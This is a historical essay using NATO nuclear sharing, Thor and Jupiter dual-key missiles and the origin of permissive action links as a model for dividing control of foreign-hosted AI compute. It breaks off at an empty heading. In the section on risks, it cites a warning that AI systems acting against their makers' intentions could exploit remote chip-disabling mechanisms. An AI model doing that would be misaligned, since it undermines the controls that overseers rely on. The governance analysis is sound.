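# NATO nuclear sharing as a model for dividing control of AI compute between host and owner

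## Nuclear sharing, hosted compute and the question of divided control

In nuclear sharing, one state keeps its nuclear weapons on an ally's territory and the ally supplies aircraft or missiles to deliver them. The main example is NATO, and the first American warheads arrived in Europe in September 1954. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, estimated that about 100 American B61 bombs remained at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American units guard them. If the United States authorized their use in a war, Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots would fly some of the bombs to their targets, and American pilots would fly the rest.

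The name "nuclear sharing" is a little misleading, because a host state gets no nuclear weapon of its own and no authority to launch one. In a February 2022 factsheet, NATO described the arrangement as the sharing of a mission and of political responsibility, and added that it "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons". The distinction matters legally because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. NATO maintains that the bombs stay under American custody and control, so the arrangement complies with the treaty. Russia disagrees, although Kristensen and colleagues recount that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the relevant articles together with NATO's existing arrangements in mind.

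Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question, because some of the costly chips that train and run the most capable AI models are in a country other than their owner's. The owner wants to be sure that the host will not take the chips over, and the host wants to be sure that the owner will not switch them off or use them for something the host never agreed to. Other states may want assurances about both. NATO nuclear sharing is an obvious place to look for a model, because it is a long-running case in which host and owner have deliberately worked out, in some detail, how to split control of something dangerous.

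### One bomb at Volkel

Volkel is a Dutch air base in the south of the Netherlands. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that it held 10 to 15 B61 bombs in 2023, in vaults that sink into the floors of 11 of the base's 32 protective aircraft shelters. Control of each bomb is divided, because no single party has ownership, custody, the technical ability to use it and the authority to decide on its use.

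The United States owns the bombs at Volkel in the sense that it holds legal title to them. *Unique squadron, unique challenges*, an undated profile of the American unit there in the Kaiserslautern American newspaper, uses the phrase "U.S. titled weapons". The base is Dutch, and the American unit is a tenant, according to Spangdahlem Air Base's *703rd Munitions Support Squadron*. Legal title entitles the United States to have the bombs back, but it does not determine who can physically get to them at a given moment.

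Custody means guarding an asset and controlling access to it. At Volkel the custodian is the 703rd Munitions Support Squadron of the US Air Force. Spangdahlem Air Base's *52nd Munitions Maintenance Group* describes the squadron's job as storing and maintaining the munitions and keeping custody of them until it receives proper authority to release them to the Dutch air force. The squadron had 140 people and was 175 miles from the nearest American installation, according to the Kaiserslautern American. A unit of that size can keep out intruders, but it probably could not hold the vaults for long against the Dutch army, so American custody depends partly on the host's continued consent.

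The technical ability to use the bomb is different again. Using it as planned requires the bomb, a code, a suitable aircraft and a trained crew. The Americans have the bomb and the code, which opens a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents arming. The Dutch have the aircraft, which since 2024 have been F-35A fighters. These are dual-capable, meaning they are certified to carry both conventional and nuclear bombs. The Dutch also have the pilots, whom the United States trains for the task, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Bomb Training At Dutch Air Base*. So the Dutch cannot use the bomb alone, but the United States could, by flying in its own dual-capable aircraft or flying the bomb out.

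Authority to decide is the most complicated of the four. Only the American president can release the bomb. According to NATO's factsheet, its use also requires approval by the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of every ally except France, and authorisation by the British prime minister, though Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear why a British leader would have to authorise the release of American weapons. The Dutch government has at most a veto over the bomb's use and cannot bring it about alone.

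*A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) shows that even the veto is uncertain by separating the rights allies have on paper from what they could do in practice. Some hosts secured strong formal rights. A 1962 agreement with Italy, for example, required any decision to use American weapons stockpiled there to be made jointly. The terms of several other hosts' agreements remain secret, and Majnemer could not cite a comparable Dutch text. The Dutch government could order its pilots not to fly, but the Americans could then keep the bomb and use their own aircraft. To stop that, the Dutch would have to close their airspace or obstruct American personnel on the base. Majnemer does not claim to know whether any host would go that far.

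These arrangements apply in peacetime. Once the squadron receives a valid release order, it hands the bomb to the Dutch air force, and a Dutch crew gains both custody and the ability to use it. The United States still owns the bomb, but ownership then gives it very little control.

### Compute, training and model weights

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms.

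During training, chips process a very large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and when training ends they are, for practical purposes, the model. A large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one data centre, because the chips must exchange intermediate results at high speed. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation for each answer. But a popular model gives a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute.

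The same chips can generally be used for both training and inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the things engineers have yet to develop. A data center built to answer customers' questions may therefore also be able to train a new model, so an agreement that permits one activity and forbids the other has to deal with equipment that can do both.

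People can count chips, lock them in a building and keep others away from them, but weights are a file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on suitable hardware elsewhere, while the original stays in place and keeps working. A bomb vault holds nothing comparable, because taking a B61 from Volkel leaves the vault empty.

Hosted compute is compute that stands in one state and is owned or controlled by a foreign state, firm or international body.

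### One data centre abroad

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in another country and fills it with its own AI chips. It rents most of the chips to an AI developer in California and the rest to ministries of the host state.

Ownership of a hosted compute site is divided. The cloud company owns the chips, a local partner may own the land and the building, and the developer owns the weights of any model it runs there. Each could lose its property without the others losing theirs.

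Custody lies with whoever guards the site and decides which technicians may enter. In a commercial data centre, these would normally be the operator's staff and contractors, many of them citizens of the host state and all of them subject to its law. No foreign troops would guard the site, so the host state might need only a court order, not force, to take custody.

The comparison with Volkel is weaker when it comes to technical ability. Using the chips requires electricity, cooling, a network connection and the right credentials. The company that owns them can log in from another continent, whereas nobody can use a gravity bomb remotely. The host can stop the chips by cutting the power, but to run them it would need the passwords, or it would have to clear the machines and install its own software. How hard this would be depends on whether the controls are in software or hardware. Sastry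 and colleagues note that many cloud providers already operate the kind of software that can enforce rules across a data centre, and that software is easier to modify than hardware controls.

Both sides of this hypothetical arrangement hold a veto, because the host controls the power supply and the company the accounts. At Volkel, the host's veto works only if the Americans rely on Dutch aircraft or the Dutch are prepared to obstruct them.

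Authority over how hosted compute is used is divided among contracts and at least two legal systems. The company's terms bind its customers, and the host state can forbid uses on its territory. The company's home government may also have a say, as the United States has had through its export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. A bomb stays unused until a single order is given, whereas a data centre runs constantly for many customers, so authority over it means deciding who may run what, and how much. Requiring a specific release before anything happens would suit a bomb, but requiring one for every job would make a data centre useless.

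### Why the question arises

Companies build AI data centres outside their home countries, and host governments often want them there. According to Sastry and colleagues, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the market for rented compute outside China in 2024. A government outside the United States and China that wants a large amount of compute soon is therefore likely to depend on a foreign owner. Hosting the chips gives it some control over them, but Sastry and colleagues warn that compute in foreign-owned data centres, like compute located abroad, may be exposed to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference.

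The other part comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that would give each party 120 days to locate its larger clusters of AI chips and gather them into declared, monitored facilities. Parties might later have to concentrate the chips in fewer facilities. This would make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. But inspecting the chips does not give the inspectors custody of them. Each facility must be in some state's territory, and the more chips an agreement gathers on one site, the more the host would gain by seizing the site.

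A jointly owned laboratory would face the same problem. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which several governments would pool money and compute for shared research. Unless the members split the project between countries, all of it would be within reach of one member's police and army.

Locks are one possible response. Sastry and colleagues cited permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts.

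### What could go wrong

Seizure means that the host state, or a faction within it such as rebel officers in a coup, takes physical control of weapons or compute. People who seize a bomb may have time to work on its lock, while people who seize a data centre may get chips they can use for their own models, as well as the weights of whatever model was running. The weights could also be stolen without seizing the building, through a bribed technician or a break-in over the network. One approach that Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to use strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. If a copy does get out, retaking the building or disabling the chips inside does not recover it.

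A host can also misuse compute, meaning use it in ways the agreement forbids, without seizing anything. The host's ministries in the example above have legitimate access to some of the chips. They might use them for mass surveillance that the contract rules out, or train a model larger than a treaty allows while declaring the work as routine inference. Cameras and seals would show nothing unusual, because nobody would have to break in. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by outward signs such as power consumption if a state were trying to deceive. Inspectors could in principle check by re-running part of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trust.

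Whoever holds the key can also misuse the compute. The owner might train a forbidden model on its chips abroad, in a country whose regulators cannot detect it. NATO's hosts have long had a similar fear. Majnemer describes allies who worried during the Cold War that the United States would fire nuclear weapons from Europe against their interests, and so pressed for a say.

Arbitrary shut-off is a separate danger, which the nuclear comparison understates. A code that makes stolen chips useless also lets whoever holds the code disable chips that nobody has stolen. A host loses nothing in peacetime if it never receives its bombs, but a host whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on foreign-controlled chips could suffer within hours if the owner, or the owner's government, turned them off in a trade dispute. Chips could also be shut off without the holder intending it. Sastry and colleagues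 warn that malicious outsiders, or AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, could exploit a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

Giving the key to an international body would change who could abuse it. The body's officials could favour some members, or a powerful member could capture it. If the body could act only with every member's consent, a single government could hold up work that the agreement allows. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to their own idea of multiparty control. They note that while a veto spreads power by preventing anyone from acting alone, it also concentrates power in each party that holds one.

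## Two-key missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, 1958–1963

For about four years, Britain and the United States each held a veto over the same nuclear missiles, American Thors with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. Thor could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so the United States wanted to station it in Britain until the first American intercontinental missiles were ready. Control was dual-key, meaning that use required a separate act by each of two parties. The term now covers many kinds of joint control, but at the Thor sites an officer from each country had to turn a physical key.

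### The Thor agreement

American negotiators wanted their own servicemen to run the sites, but the British government resisted because of political pressure at home, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, kept nuclear warheads under American control, so Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads.

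Britain and the United States signed the missile agreement on 22 February 1958. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958) sets out its terms. The United States would supply the missiles and train the crews, and Britain would provide the sites. The missiles would become British property as soon as Britain could man and operate them. The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Any launch would need a joint decision by the two governments. The agreement would run for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice.

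The Royal Air Force (RAF) received 60 missiles, a number that does not appear in the published text. The RAF formed 20 squadrons to operate them, each with three missiles at its own site, and grouped the sites around four main bases in eastern England and the Midlands. About 1,000 officers and men ran each group of five sites.

The United States could have kept firmer custody of the warheads by storing them all at one airfield, but the missiles might then have taken up to 57 hours to make ready. Instead, it kept the warheads at the launch sites and relied on an American key, rather than distance, to stop the British from using them alone. This was somewhat less secure, but the crews needed only about 15 minutes to make the missiles ready.

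### From "START" to lift-off

A launch order had to reach each site twice. The prime minister's order would go in code through the headquarters of RAF Bomber Command at High Wycombe to the British launch crew. The president's would go separately through the US 7th Air Division, also at High Wycombe, to an American "authentication officer" who served with the crew. The countdown then had five phases, which the Harrington Museum lists:

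1. The RAF launch control officer turned his key to "START". This set off an automatic sequence, which began with checks of the equipment and targeting data and the alignment of the guidance system.
2. The shelter covering the missile rolled back and the missile rose to the vertical.
3. Kerosene and liquid oxygen flowed into the tanks.
4. The missile switched to internal power. The American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", which allowed the warhead to arm and the countdown to continue.
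5. The tanks came up to pressure, the engines started and the missile lifted off. The guidance system sent the final arming signal in flight.

An RAF crew could raise and fuel a missile without any American action. The American officer acted only very late in the countdown. Based on average timings, a missile held at the end of the third phase was just under three minutes from lift-off.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had told Parliament in April 1957 that only British personnel could fire the rockets, while the Americans would have "negative control" through the warhead. This was a fair description, since each government could veto a launch. If the prime minister refused, the RAF officer would not turn his key, and the United States had no missile crew on the site to take over. If the president refused, the countdown would stop before the engines started. The British veto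 was much stronger than the Dutch one at Volkel, which the Americans could bypass by using their own aircraft.

The keys gave much less protection against force, because anyone who held a key could turn it. The American officer worked among British airmen, usually on a disused wartime airfield behind a chain-link fence, with few other Americans nearby. If RAF mutineers had overpowered him, the American veto would have depended on whether other custodians could disable the warhead in time. Americans who overpowered the British crew would have gained the British key, but would still have needed people who could fuel and launch the rocket. The arrangement relied on the fact that neither event was likely between such close allies.

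The keys also did not prevent the two officers from acting together without orders. Each was supposed to wait for a coded message from his own government, but the machinery would work without it. The coded locks that came later were meant to prevent this.

### Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey

The United States offered a similar missile, Jupiter, to its NATO allies on the continent. Most refused it, many because they feared provoking the Soviet Union or stirring up opposition at home. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that only Italy and Turkey accepted. In October 1959 Turkey agreed to take 15 missiles, which it would own, while the warheads remained American. The United States trained allied forces to operate the weapons it supplied under this policy. An Italian air force brigade supported the Jupiter bases in Italy.

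On paper, control was divided much as it was in Britain, but in practice the hosts' position was weaker. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, notes that Italy had a formal veto over the use of its Jupiters. In an emergency, however, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, had effective power to use them. According to the Archive's history of American weapons in Turkey, the United States had formal custody of the weapons there, but it was sometimes unclear who really controlled them until President Kennedy's administration began to tighten the arrangements.

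In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union might respond to an American attack on Cuba by striking the Jupiter bases in Turkey. Officers at the bases might then conclude that a general war had begun and fire their missiles. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff send new orders forbidding such a launch.

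Two days later, a few hours before announcing the naval blockade of Cuba, Kennedy asked whether they had done so. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* gives the exchange. Nitze replied that the Chiefs objected because a new order would compromise their standing instructions, which already required the president's authorisation. But he also reported their view that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the "European Defense Plan". Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze said it was nuclear war.

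Kennedy insisted, and within an hour the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent the NATO commander an urgent message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without specific authorisation from the president. If the bases came under attack and anyone tried to fire the missiles, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons".

That last instruction covered attempts by host crews to fire against American wishes. But Kennedy was at least as worried about the Americans. An American officer who believed that his country was under attack might willingly turn his key, and if the Turkish officer beside him made the same mistake, the second key would not prevent a launch. Kennedy's remedy was another order to the same American officers, which would work only if it reached them and they obeyed it under fire.

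### The removal of the missiles

The crisis also ended the Jupiter deployment. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They arranged that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and that the United States would pledge not to invade the island and remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months". They did not discuss Italy. According to the National Security Archive, Washington also removed the Italian missiles to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

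Only nine American officials knew of the bargain at the time, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. American officials did not tell the host governments about it. They said instead that the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerous, and that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would replace them in the Mediterranean. This argument had some merit. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told his Italian counterpart that the alliance needed a weapon less vulnerable to "sabotage or direct attack", and a liquid-fuelled missile at a fixed site was vulnerable to both. But when the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara whether they had made a deal with Moscow, both denied it.

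Turkey was harder to persuade. Its defence minister told McNamara that withdrawing the Jupiters would damage Turkish confidence in the United States and leave his country feeling alone. Turkish officials asked for full Turkish crews on the Polaris submarines. American negotiators refused, but offered to deliver fighter-bombers earlier if the talks on dismantling the Jupiters made progress. The US Air Force removed the missiles from Italy and Turkey in April 1963. According to Criss's *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, the United States abandoned the idea of placing strategic missiles in other NATO countries after the Cuban missile crisis.

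The host countries' rights over launches gave them little power to stop the United States from removing the missiles. They had some legal protection, and a senior State Department official warned in November 1962 that removing the Jupiters without Italian and Turkish consent would expose the United States to the charge of breaking its agreements. Washington sought consent but concealed its main reason for asking.

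Britain owned its Thors outright, but it too relied on the United States to keep them in service, because all the spare parts came from there. McNamara told the British defence minister that American support would end after October 1964. The British government stood the squadrons down in the summer of 1963, a few months after the agreement's five-year minimum ended. Thor had always been a stopgap, and according to the National Security Archive, its technical flaws made it easy for both governments to give it up. Still, whoever supplies a weapon's parts can eventually put it out of service by withholding them, regardless of who owns it or holds the keys.

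### Promises to consult

American bombers also operated from British bases, with American crews and bombs. Unlike Thor, they could be used without any act by a British officer. For the bombers, Britain relied on understandings about consultation, most of which the two governments kept secret.

Britain had once had a stronger guarantee in the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use nuclear weapons without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this arrangement. In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman assured the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would consult London before using the bomb unless the United States was under attack. Attlee asked for this in writing. Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. In the communiqué, he promised only to keep the British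 government informed.

The British did better on the narrower question of American bases in Britain. From January 1952 the agreed public formula was that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The National Security Archive calls the quoted phrase an escape clause. Under it, an American president could decide that circumstances did not allow a joint decision.

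Macmillan sought a firmer procedure in 1958, and that June the American diplomat Robert Murphy and the British official Sir Patrick Dean agreed on one. Under the US and UK Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would speak personally before committing nuclear forces in Britain to an attack. The procedure covered Thor missiles, American strategic bombers in Britain and some British bombers. It did not cover American forces elsewhere, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its air force units from Britain and redeploy them, so the same aircraft could attack from another country without this consultation.

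The leaders might also have had very little time to talk. An *Aide Memoire* of May 1958 recommended a procedure that would allow a decision within the expected period of radar warning. It accepted that different arrangements would be needed once ballistic missiles became the main threat and shortened that period. Under the June report, American commanders who received warning of an imminent attack could send bombers towards their targets before the leaders had spoken. The crews would turn back at a set line unless they received further instructions.

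Macmillan tried again in 1960, when the United States wanted to base Polaris submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland. He suggested that the two governments decide jointly on any missile launch within 100 miles of Britain. President Eisenhower agreed not to launch from British territorial waters without British consent, but beyond them he promised only to take "every possible step" to consult Britain and other allies. Macmillan wanted to publish the arrangement, but the Pentagon objected, so he settled for what he called a gentleman's agreement.

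A promise of this kind differs from a key mainly in what happens if nobody acts. A Thor would stay on the ground unless the RAF officer turned his key, but American bombers could still attack if the president did not telephone the prime minister. The Thor agreement said the joint decision was to be made "in the light of the circumstances at the time", which was almost the same escape clause as in the understanding on bases. The clause hardly mattered for Thor, because the missile needed a British crew and a British key however urgent the circumstances.

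A key also stays in place when governments change. The consultation understandings were personal assurances, so the British asked each new president to renew them, as Kennedy did in February 1961 and Lyndon Johnson in February 1964. The public could know about a key, but Washington insisted on keeping the understandings secret, partly because other NATO governments might otherwise ask for the same. If a president had broken his word, the British government would have found out too late to do anything about it.

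The two governments described their agreement differently. British ministers told the House of Commons that the use of the bases was a matter for joint decision, and Macmillan said it was "absolutely untrue" that the president alone would decide when to launch the Thors. American officials let the British speak of joint decisions but privately denied having given anything up. A State Department memorandum of May 1958 ruled out any limit on American freedom of action, while urging that the two countries act together as far as possible. The wording on the bases fit both accounts, which is probably why both governments could accept it. There was much less room for disagreement over Thor, because the missile clearly needed two keys.

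The question returned in 1983, when the United States was preparing to base cruise missiles in Britain. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, reports that Lord Kennet asked the government what it would cost to have an arrangement like Thor's for the new missiles. Lord Belstead replied for the government that Britain had owned and manned Thor and had paid for nearly all of it, apart from the small American force that guarded the warheads. He then turned to what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself, so he was assuming that Britain would have to buy the missiles if it wanted a key.

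## The 1960 inspection of NATO bases and the invention of the coded lock

A Thor missile could not launch until an American officer turned his key, but allied fighter-bombers had no such key. From 1960, some of them stood on alert at European bases with complete American nuclear bombs attached. Only a few American custodians were there to stop an allied pilot from taking off without permission.

American law appeared to forbid this. In late 1960, members of the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons went to Europe to inspect the arrangements. They returned with the idea for what became the permissive action link, a lock that would keep a bomb from working even if the Americans on the base lost control of it.

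### Possession and custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which argued with the armed forces over custody for years. The Defense Department did not gain full custody of the weapons at military storage sites until 1959, according to an internal Pentagon study, the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

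Congress rewrote the act in 1954, and Section 92 now prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. Amendments in 1958 let the United States give allies more design information and some non-nuclear parts of weapons, but the ban on possession stayed. While Congress was considering those amendments, Defense Department officials assured it that American forces would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them.

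The word "custody" does not appear in the act. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, seems to have introduced it in December 1957, when he offered to place warheads in Europe "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters then defined custody as enough American control over access that nobody could get at a weapon without authority except by an act of force, but it did not specify how much force. A bomb in a locked American bunker clearly met this standard, and a bomb hanging under an allied aircraft with one American standing beside it arguably did too, since somebody would have to push the American aside.

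The Defense Department read the term loosely to keep weapons ready for use. It told Congress that American custodians would hold back at least one essential part of each weapon wherever they could do so without a "gross violation of the principle of military readiness". It argued that fitting this part to missiles such as Thor and Jupiter at the last moment would take too long, and that the American officer's control over the launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. The State Department accepted a similar argument for the loaded aircraft, on the understanding that they would stay on the ground until an attack was imminent.

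James Ramey, the congressional committee's staff director, rejected this reasoning in his 1960 paper *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He thought the two-key system gave the United States joint custody at most, and that the government should have put the change to Congress before making it. He acknowledged that there might be good technical and operational reasons for attaching the warheads in advance.

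### Fifteen bases in eight countries

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and unusual powers. The law required the Defense Department to keep it fully informed, and required military agreements to share nuclear information with an ally to go before the committee for 60 days, during which Congress could block them. Yet General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, decided in January 1960 to put complete weapons on allied alert aircraft, and the committee complained that it heard of this only after the new procedures were in effect.

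Five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, toured the bases in November and December 1960. The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission went with them, as did Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was advising the committee. The committee told President Kennedy in a letter that the group had visited more than 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). Holifield warned Kennedy about the danger of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called the "fictional" custody system.

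He was blunter in private. According to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he said that custody had effectively passed to the allies. He worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist parties, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers of the host state seized the weapons. The members had also found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris.

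In its report, the subcommittee expressed "serious doubt" that the loaded aircraft and missiles were consistent with section 92, but it did not insist on unloading them. It argued that if the government wanted some form of joint possession, the government should ask Congress to change the law openly. The members offered six options for changing the law or avoiding the need to, ranging from complete American possession to the transfer of weapons to individual allies.

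Ramey had been writing about custody "fictions" before the tour began, so the members may have been looking for evidence of something they already believed. They were also defending their own committee's authority against the Pentagon. But a State Department official who had no such stake joined a separate inspection in April 1962 and came to much the same conclusion. His report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), describes how custody worked day to day.

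The Americans at the air force sites carried pistols for their own protection and accounted for the weapons, but they did not guard the sites or control who entered the fenced areas. The host's forces supplied the sentries, a team of about five to deal with intruders, a reserve company on the base, and a battalion that could arrive within four hours. Allied troops even helped to make the Americans follow the rule that no one could be left alone with a weapon. "Allied forces could easily help themselves to the mated weapons", the official wrote, and he found no effective American plan to prevent it. The previous August, State and Defense Department lawyers had defended the legality of the arrangements partly on the ground that Americans controlled access.

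He was no more impressed by the Jupiter sites. Six Americans served at each group of three missiles, usually with only one on patrol, and they could not reach the warheads unless host crews lowered the missiles. Evacuating all the warheads would take 45 hours, even with the hosts' help and enough aircraft. American custody there was "essentially symbolic". He thought a "technical assault (without battery)" now seemed enough to satisfy the rule that taking a weapon must require an act of force.

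A member of the committee's staff went on what was apparently the same inspection, and Holifield drew a more optimistic conclusion from it. He told Lemnitzer that security had greatly improved since 1960 and that the armed forces were taking more care to choose emotionally stable custodians. Both men may have been right, since better custodians would be less likely to do something mad but still could not hold off a battalion from the host country.

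### Kennedy's halt

Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. On 16 January 1961, four days before Kennedy took office, President Eisenhower had approved a plan to send more weapons abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission put the plan on hold so that Kennedy could review it. He let it go ahead on 20 May but without additional weapons for allied forces, while deliveries to American units in Europe continued.

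The halt in deliveries lasted until the spring of 1962. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May at which Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the committee that about 500 warheads had been in Europe when deliveries stopped. He was apparently counting only those meant for allied forces. The government now intended to send about 1,000 more. He explained that the United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles built to carry nuclear weapons, and had to supply the warheads or be accused of bad faith. He conceded that this was doing things in the wrong order.

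Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation, not dispersal, and asked why the allies' strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, replied that going back on the commitment would hurt NATO and that the alliance might break up into separate national nuclear forces.

Kennedy attached conditions. Turkish strike aircraft would get no weapons for the time being, and no aircraft on alert, American or allied, would carry the more powerful two-stage bombs. Coded locks, then known as permissive links, were to have top priority, starting with the Jupiters. But when Holifield asked about the timing, Gilpatric said that the new weapons would go out before the locks were on, so the halt ended with only a promise of locks. Officials still seem to have thought that much depended on them. When a committee aide asked whether the government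 would explain publicly how custody of the loaded aircraft worked, he was told that more detail would be undesirable until the permissive link had made American custody more effective.

### From Agnew's suggestion to NSAM 160

Agnew had proposed the lock during the tour. Holifield recalled to Lemnitzer that the idea was an electronic device whose master control would stay with the Americans, so that people who seized a weapon could not use it. When the committee got home, it took the suggestion to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories said they could have something ready quickly.

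Engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had already been working on combination locks for warheads, though at a low level until 1960. In the spring of 1961 they showed Congress a prototype of an electromechanical lock. The engineers are said to have called it a "proscribed action link" until officers complained that "proscribed" means "forbidden". It appears in the transcript of the meeting with Lemnitzer as "Prescribed Action Link".

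The Berlin crisis of 1961 added urgency. On 31 August Kennedy asked for measures to strengthen control over the weapons in Europe, and General Partridge, who headed a task force on command and control, reported that autumn. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a summary of his findings for the president, described the permissive link as a combination lock on the warhead. The custodians would receive the combination only once someone with authority had approved firing. Partridge thought the weapons for American forces were adequately safeguarded against seizure, but he wanted stronger safeguards on those earmarked for the allies and urged the government to give the lock priority.

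By the following May the technical work was far enough along for Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, to set out the choices. His paper is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962). Wiesner thought the president should first ask what the lock was for, and he described four possible purposes, from the least technically difficult to the most.

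A lock could serve four purposes. It could stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon, which existing safeguards already did in part. It could meet the legal and political requirement for American control. It could prevent American or allied units from using weapons without permission during a crisis or battle. It could also make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner warned that the available equipment could not fully achieve this last aim. That required a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, which nobody had yet developed.

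The estimates that the White House attached to the order show that his five options differed in which weapons would get locks. He did not match a programme to each threat.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
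| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including the British | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | As option 3, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those on American aircraft and missiles in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
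| 5 | As option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

The choice of option still determined which threats the locks could address. Options 1 to 3 would have restrained allies and anyone who seized an ally's weapons, and would have helped with the legal problem of foreign possession. Only options 4 and 5 would also have restrained an American commander who decided under attack to use his own bombs.

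On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose option 5. His order, NSAM 160, committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon already sent or due to be sent to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". It also ordered urgent research on more advanced devices. It gives no reason for including the American forces.

Fear of unauthorised use by Americans was probably one reason for the locks. A 1961 review of NATO policy led by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, recommended that local commanders should not use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone he had delegated it to. Kennedy approved a policy directive based on the review in April 1961. A lock would enforce such a rule on an officer inclined to ignore it.

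Diplomacy also mattered, because locking only the allies' weapons would have shown them that Washington trusted its own soldiers and not theirs. Holifield complained to Lemnitzer that officials from the White House, State and Defense kept arguing for "uniformity", meaning that American and allied units should follow the same rules. The administration had already applied this idea to two-stage bombs, which it took off American alert aircraft after deciding to withhold them from allied ones. Bundy defended uniformity at the May briefing, at least for forces with the same mission, though he admitted that it was not absolute.

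Kennedy had little financial reason to lock only the allied weapons. Locking the American ones as well added $13.2 million and eight months to option 3. Wiesner advised him that he could decide purely on policy grounds, because every option was technically possible at a relatively small cost.

The committee that had asked for the lock disliked this outcome. Holifield said that the programme went "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and he saw no need for locks on weapons that were on American ships and entirely under American control. But the Pentagon's history lists a lock on all weapons in NATO Europe among his own subcommittee's recommendations. The members may have meant all the weapons assigned to allies, or they may have changed their minds when they saw how the locks might affect American units.

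### How a permissive action link works

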